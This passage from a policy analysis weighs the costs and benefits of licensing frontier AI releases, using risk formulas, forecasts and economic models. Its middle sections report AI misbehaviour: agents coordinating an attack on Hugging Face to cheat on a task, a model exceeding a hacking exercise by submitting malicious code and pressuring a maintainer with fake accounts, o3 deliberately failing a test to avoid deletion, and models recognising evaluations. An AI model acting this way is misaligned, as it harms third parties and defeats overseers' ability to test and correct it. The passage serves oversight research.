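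Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model in their own research, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026) got a similar result in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, but they used the same forecasting model, so this is not independent confirmation. Lifland thinks reducing the risk enough would take many years of slowing down, which would require an agreement with China.

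Many employees of frontier developers doubt that any one company can slow down alone. In July 2026, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asks the American government to support international tools for slowing AI research. Axios compared the problem to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone slow down. Amodei, who has the most reason to defend the Race to the Top, wrote in September that investing in safety was no longer enough and that developers also had to slow the pace.

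### A licence that binds every rival

A common safety standard is the usual solution to such a dilemma, and under Armstrong and colleagues' formula it would reduce the risk more than driving firms out. In the table, a race among five teams that know nothing of one another's ability has a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If a licence drove two of them out and had no other effect, the risk would fall to 33 per cent. If it kept all five but made each reach a safety level of 0.9, the risk would fall to 10 per cent. The teams' order in the race would stay the same, because the requirement takes the same amount off every score.

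The standard would still help if one of the five developers were abroad and exempt. That developer would do best by choosing a safety level of about 0.78, and would then win about a third of the time instead of a fifth. The overall risk would be about 14 per cent, which is a good deal worse than under universal coverage but still far below 60 per cent. An exempt developer that cared less about a disaster would choose a lower safety level, so the risk would be higher.

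An equal licence would therefore probably ease the race, but only at the stage it covers and only if officials can tell careful developers from careless ones. A licence to release a model would leave developers free to race in training and internal use, and could speed up those stages if developers rushed to join the agency's queue.

Since most of the safety benefit comes from the common standard, a licence that also reduced the number of developers would add little safety. It could also leave officials with fewer developers to compare when judging what is achievable. A company whose agents cheat in 60 per cent of runs cannot plausibly claim that cheating is unavoidable when a rival has reduced it to 0.8 per cent. Employees who care about safety could lose influence too, because they have more of it when they can take their skills elsewhere, which is how Amodei says good practices spread.

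An agency would find it harder to refuse a developer that had few rivals. While Fable 5 was suspended, Anthropic's customers could turn to OpenAI or Google. If hospitals, banks and government departments depended on one or two developers, suspending a dangerous model would disrupt their work immediately, and officials would face great pressure to leave it running.

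## How much catastrophic risk approval could remove, and how much would justify it

The yearly risk that a licence removes, which has to be large enough to cover the licence's costs, breaks down into four quantities that people can argue about one at a time:

yearly risk removed = p × s × d × (1 − m).

Here p is the annual chance of an AI catastrophe if developers carry on as they do now, and s is the share of that danger that comes from models a release review would cover. The variable d is the chance that the review stops a danger the developer would otherwise have let through, and m is the share of the stopped danger that arises anyway because developers outside the law's reach release something similar.

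If, for illustration, p is 1 per cent, s is 0.4, d is 0.3 and m is 0.25, the licence would remove 1 per cent × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.75 (that is, 1 − m), or 0.09 percentage points, of risk a year. The yearly chance of catastrophe would fall from 1 per cent to 0.91 per cent. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, that reduction is worth $90 billion a year. A licence that cost $50 billion a year would have to remove at least 0.05 percentage points of risk a year to break even. The licence in the example removes more than that, though not by a wide margin.

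All these values are invented. The table changes one at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Quantity | Example | Yearly benefit at a pessimistic value | Yearly benefit at an optimistic value | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, yearly chance of catastrophe | 1% | $9 billion (0.1%) | $900 billion (10%) | 0.56% |
| s, share that a release review covers | 0.4 | $22.5 billion (0.1) | $180 billion (0.8) | 0.22 |
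| d, chance that the review stops the danger | 0.3 | $15 billion (0.05) | $180 billion (0.6) | 0.17 |
| m, share that moves elsewhere | 0.25 | $30 billion (0.75) | $120 billion (0) | 0.58 |

("Pessimistic" and "optimistic" refer to the value of the licence, so a high chance of catastrophe counts as optimistic.)

Halving any one of p, s or d halves the benefit. Informed people might disagree about s or d by a factor of ten or so, but they disagree about p by a factor of several hundred, so the answer usually depends mostly on p.

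The size of the loss matters just as much. The $100 trillion loss is roughly a year of the world's output, or ten million deaths at $10 million each. If the disaster killed the same share of people in every country, about 4 per cent of the dead would be American. An agency that counted only those deaths would value the same licence at $3.6 billion a year. If the disaster killed everyone, American deaths alone would come to about $3,400 trillion, and the licence would break even by cutting the annual risk by 0.0015 percentage points.

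### How far estimates of the danger differ

More than 2,500 AI researchers answered a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues about existential risk from AI, meaning human extinction or something comparable. The median estimate was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question, and the average was above 10 per cent (Jones 2025, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*).

The researchers surveyed were estimating risk over more than one year, so whether their answers justify the licence in the example depends on when people expect the danger to arrive. A 5 per cent risk spread over 50 years is about 0.1 per cent a year, which is too low to justify it. A 10 per cent risk concentrated in the next ten years is about 1 per cent a year, which is high enough.

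The forecasters at the AI Futures Project are far more worried. Their *How to pace the US frontier* gives an example in which AI needs 18 months to get from fully automating coding to beating top human experts at nearly every mental task. In that example, going through the period at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance that AI irreversibly takes control, or about 60 per cent a year. The group's median forecasts for when the period starts range from 2027 to 2030. With p at 60 per cent, the example licence would be worth $5.4 trillion a year, and its cost would be small by comparison.

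*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) points out that economists' work on existential risk assumes that a misaligned superintelligence would harm humans. Some people reject this premise and would put p much lower, though the chance that people misuse a model to make a weapon would remain.

### Accidents that happened before release

Some of the best-documented accidents of 2026 happened while developers or officials were testing models. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the July attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board.

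Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used the board to try to cheat on the task OpenAI had set them. About 700 joined the attack to get the answers. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal model that OpenAI had never released, so a release review would not have covered it. An OpenAI team had noticed an agent using the board in late May, about six weeks before the attack, and the company took another week after the attack to work out what had happened.

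Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident in July. It had given Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access but without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) found that this caused no real-world harm.

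Anthropic had already given Mythos 5 to selected partners, so a licence might have covered it, but the accident happened because officials were testing the model. A licence would require more such tests, which would add a little danger.

We cannot infer s from these incidents. Developers and agencies keep records of their own tests, so they are more likely to discover an accident there than a stranger quietly misusing a released model. Also, none of the incidents was close to a catastrophe. We can estimate s roughly by dividing the danger by type. If half of it comes from people misusing models, a release review might cover 70 per cent of that half. If the other half comes from models escaping control, often inside the companies that built them, the review might cover only 10 per cent of it. Then s is 0.35 plus 0.05, or the 0.4 in the example.

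A law that also covered internal use, as the SAFE AI Act draft would, could raise s to 0.8 and double the benefit to $180 billion, but it would also cost developers more.

### Whether testers would notice

To stop a dangerous model, the agency has to finish its review, its tests have to reveal the danger, and officials have to act on the result. If the chances of these steps are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.8, then d, the chance that all three happen, is 0.3. If the agency could finish only 40% of its reviews before the deadline, d would be 0.16 and the benefit would fall to $48 billion, just below the cost.

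The Hugging Face investigation shows how reviewers could run short of time. Jackson and Ford report that the three investigators had six days to examine well over a thousand long transcripts and more than a million message-board entries. They relied on an OpenAI model, Sol, for much of the work, although Sol had taken part in the activity they were investigating. OpenAI did not give them access to the unreleased model that most of the agents ran on, and limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July. A licensing agency could demand better access by law, but it would still need time to review the material.

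Testing can also stop. AISI paused its most dangerous cyber tests after its July accident and resumed most of its testing only around the start of October, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If an American licence had depended on those tests, a pause of about two months could have delayed every frontier developer at once.

Some evidence suggests that government testing finds real weaknesses. Testers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) look for "universal jailbreaks", general methods of getting past a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, about a 40-fold increase, according to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI works with developers on their safeguards,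 so it may deserve some of the credit, though the developers might have improved them anyway.

The testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tried. A licensing agency that refused every model with a jailbreak would therefore refuse them all. The agency would instead have to decide how many hours a model must resist attack, and developers would have a strong incentive to lobby over that number.

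Testing whether a model would choose to do harm is harder than testing whether it can, because the model may recognise the test. Apollo Research (2026), a safety laboratory, warns that a model capable of deception could behave well in tests and differently in use, and that more capable models will probably be better at hiding their awareness of being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test containing a hidden note that said high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers, then deliberately failed the test.

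Models seem to be recognising tests more often. In 43 per cent of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, internal signs that the model was aware of being tested were linked to a choice it made, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A regulator would need to know both before relying on such an audit.

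British officials have reached similar conclusions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that help overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), a study of the July accident, found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. The model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

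Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence against a model even if its reasoning treats the situation as simulated. An agency that followed this advice would miss fewer dangerous models but might refuse some that would behave well in real use. Cheating can also cause false alarms, since a model that cheats on a hacking test may look more skilled than it is. UK AISI treats its counts of cheating as minimums because its monitor may miss some cases.

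A licence might also reduce risk without refusing anyone, if developers fixed faults before applying because they expected officials to look. Nobody has measured the size of this effect in AI. Overall, a d of 0.3 seems reasonable for tests of whether a model can help someone make a weapon, but too high for tests of whether a model would deceive its developer.

### Danger that moves elsewhere

Blocking a model removes danger only until someone else releases an equivalent one. If the blocked model would have been dangerous for a year, and a developer outside the law releases an equivalent after t months, the licence prevents t/12 of the danger, so m, the share that remains, is 1 − t/12. At the break-even m of 0.58, the lag is about five months.

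In early December 2026, the best open-weight model, from a Chinese developer, was about three months behind the best closed ones. At that lag, m is 0.75 and the licence in the example is worth only $30 billion a year. The AI Futures Project estimates the American lead over China at four to eight months, which gives a benefit of $40 billion to $80 billion, a range that includes the cost.

The lag might be longer if officials kept a model off the market, because competitors could not train on its outputs. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped, because much of its progress depends on American models and algorithms. But blocking one model would not stop American progress, so the lag is probably between those estimates. It would be shorter if a foreign government stole the blocked model's weights, and the group thinks American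 companies could not reliably prevent such a theft.

The calculation also leaves out what people could do with the time. Five months might be long enough to fix the software flaws that a dangerous model could exploit, so a foreign copy would do less harm. Developing vaccines against a new pathogen would take longer. The risk of a model escaping control is less likely to be the same abroad, because it depends on how each developer trains and guards its systems. A foreign developer might be more careful or much less careful.

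### What to subtract

The $50 billion cost is as uncertain as the benefit, but it could break down as follows. Complying with twenty reviews a year at $50 million each would cost $1 billion. If each year's new models would bring their users benefits worth $300 billion a year, delaying them by a month would cost $25 billion. Weaker competition might do $10 billion of harm through higher prices and slower improvement, and lobbying might waste $4 billion, more than a hundred times what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia now spend on it in a year. The last $10 billion is for the danger of concentrated power, assuming that the licence adds 0.01 percentage points to the yearly chance of a $100 trillion disaster caused by someone who controls the most powerful AI and faces no rival.

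On these figures, delay accounts for half the cost. The licence would stop paying for itself if the average wait exceeded about 2.6 months.

Lobbying is a small cost in this list, but it could also reduce the licence's benefit. If lobbyists persuaded officials to approve half of the dangerous models they would otherwise have stopped, d would fall from 0.3 to 0.15 and the licence would lose $45 billion of its value, eleven times the cost of the lobbying itself.

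The allowance for concentrated power is the hardest to defend, because nobody has a good way to estimate it. If it were 0.09 percentage points instead of 0.01, the licence would add as much danger as it removed. The AI Futures Project, which wants strong regulation, thinks the best system would cap the risk each company may run, perhaps at 1 per cent a month, with outside assessors estimating the risk. But it worries that companies would pressure the assessors, and that a hostile government could use the system to punish a company it disliked, because nobody could prove that an assessor's judgement was biased.

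The group also proposes a cruder rule that would be harder to abuse. Every frontier developer would have to use at least 70 per cent of its computing to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research that it publishes. The rule would treat every company equally, and auditors could catch cheating more easily. But it would slow safe and unsafe work alike, and most of the extra time would come at an early stage, when the group thinks time is less valuable.

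### What economic models recommend

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how long a society should keep using an AI that makes it richer but might kill everyone. In his simplest model, consumption grows at rate g while AI is in use, and there is a yearly chance δ of extinction. Society should stop when

v = g/δ,

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. As people get richer, v rises, because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more.

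With 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent yearly risk, society should stop when v reaches 10. If v starts at 6 and every doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, v reaches 10 after 40 years, by which time the cumulative risk of extinction is 33 per cent. If the gains from extra income shrink faster, as many economists assume (a curvature of 2 instead of 1), society should stop after about four and a half years, at a cumulative risk of 4 per cent. Changing this one assumption therefore reduces the acceptable risk about eightfold.

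Larger risks can be worth taking if AI also helps people live longer, because forgoing AI would then also mean earlier deaths. *The AI Dilemma*, which extends the model and is written for non-economists, finds that the case for accepting high risks is weaker if the economy would grow even without advanced AI.

In a 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI will arrive and estimates how much to spend on making it safer. His rough estimate multiplies the effectiveness of spending by the risk and by the value of a life. If raising spending by 1 per cent cuts the risk by 0.01 per cent, the risk is 1 per cent, and a life is worth 180 years of consumption, then 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 gives about 1.8 per cent of GDP. In his fuller model, optimal spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for a decade under his main assumptions, including a 1 per cent risk over the whole decade. Across 10 million simulations with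 varied assumptions, optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent.

A licence that cost $50 billion would take less than 0.2 per cent of American GDP, which looks cheap beside those figures. But Jones's recommendation depends on the spending being effective. In 33.1 per cent of his simulations the best amount to spend was zero, mainly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. A licence whose tests missed most dangers would be poor value even if heavy spending on safety were justified. Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* praises the paper's boldness and notes the "huge uncertainty" about its inputs.

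*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models how quickly a society should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful, when it learns about the dangers over time. In the model, the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a more productive technology should be adopted more slowly. Firms adopt it too quickly because they do not bear all of the damage.

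This supports some government control over the pace of release, but it fits a single yes-or-no licence badly. Acemoglu and Lensman found that a uniform rule for all sectors helps but generally isn't enough. A licence with conditions would come closer to their advice, for example by allowing a model in software companies a year before allowing it to run power stations.

Newer papers model the race between developers directly. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* starts from the AI Futures Project's 75 per cent catastrophic risk over 18 months. In its model, the risk would fall to 53.6 per cent if a rule made every developer spend a quarter of its computing on safety research without slowing its capability research. A common limit on capability research, set at the level best for the developers as a group, would lengthen the period from 18 months to 69 and cut the risk to 4.1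 per cent.

In the paper's model, the White House accord of September 2026 does not slow the race, because it does not limit capability research. A release licence would not limit it either. The paper also gives a reason to be careful about burdening open developers. If every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace. But real companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can use what they publish.

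The value of a slowdown depends on how much safety research achieves in the extra time. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a government that promises to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling and to delay AI by no more than a year. In this scenario, the most advanced model poses about 57 times the risk the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the risk nearly six times. With all computing devoted to safety, that takes at least 17 of the 30 available months.

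If safety research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could keep both promises. At the lowest productivity at which one of his policies can keep both, that policy reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would get from AI services over five years. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is. According to Gan, *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) shows that, under such uncertainty, a speed limit that adjusts as evidence arrives gives the best guarantee against the worst case.

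The licence in the example removes 9 per cent of the total risk. The AI Futures Project's cap on risk would remove almost half, from 75 per cent to about 40, and Gan's policies would remove more. The cap and Gan's policies would also cover training and internal use. The comparison is rough because Gan's models take their starting figures from the AI Futures Project and do not confirm its estimates.

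### Why expected values are disputed

Multiplying a small chance by a huge loss is a standard way to compare policies, but it can give strange results when nobody knows the chance. One problem is that the result can depend on how forecasts are combined. If nine experts put the yearly risk at 0.05 per cent and a tenth puts it at 10 per cent, the average is about 1 per cent, which is high enough for the licence in the example to pay for itself. The median is 0.05 per cent, which is far too low. Using the average lets one alarmed expert decide the policy, but the median ignores that expert, who might have noticed something the others missed.

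Counting future generations can make even a tiny risk of catastrophe outweigh any present cost. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that democratic governments should not use this reasoning, because it would justify imposing extreme sacrifices on people alive today. They think governments do not need it, since ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Jones's estimates, which give no weight to future generations, also support spending much more.

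Ordinary cost-benefit analysis doesn't settle the question either, because critics of licensing can make the same kind of argument. A small chance that a licence helps some company or government gain permanent control over powerful AI would also outweigh the ordinary costs. With a speculative danger on each side, the result depends on which one people find easier to imagine.

The case for delaying irreversible decisions while people are still learning is more solid. It favours reviewing a model before anyone publishes its weights, but it also favours caution about creating an agency that would be hard to abolish. *Radical Optionality* describes a similar dilemma, in which a government that acts too early risks locking in bad rules and one that acts too late may have lost the chance to govern AI. It proposes building up the government's capacity now, before anyone knows which rules it will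 need.

Finally, the four quantities are not independent. For example, AI models might be equally likely to be deceptive or honest. If they are deceptive, p is 1.9 per cent and tests stop only a tenth of the dangers. If they are honest, p is 0.1 per cent and tests stop half. On average, p is still 1 per cent and the share of dangers stopped is still 0.3, as in the example. But the licence now removes an average of only 0.036 percentage points of risk a year, worth $36 billion, which is less than the licence costs. The more someone's estimate of the danger rests on models that can fool their testers, the less a release test is worth to them, and the more reason they have to prefer limits on training that do not depend on a model's good behaviour.
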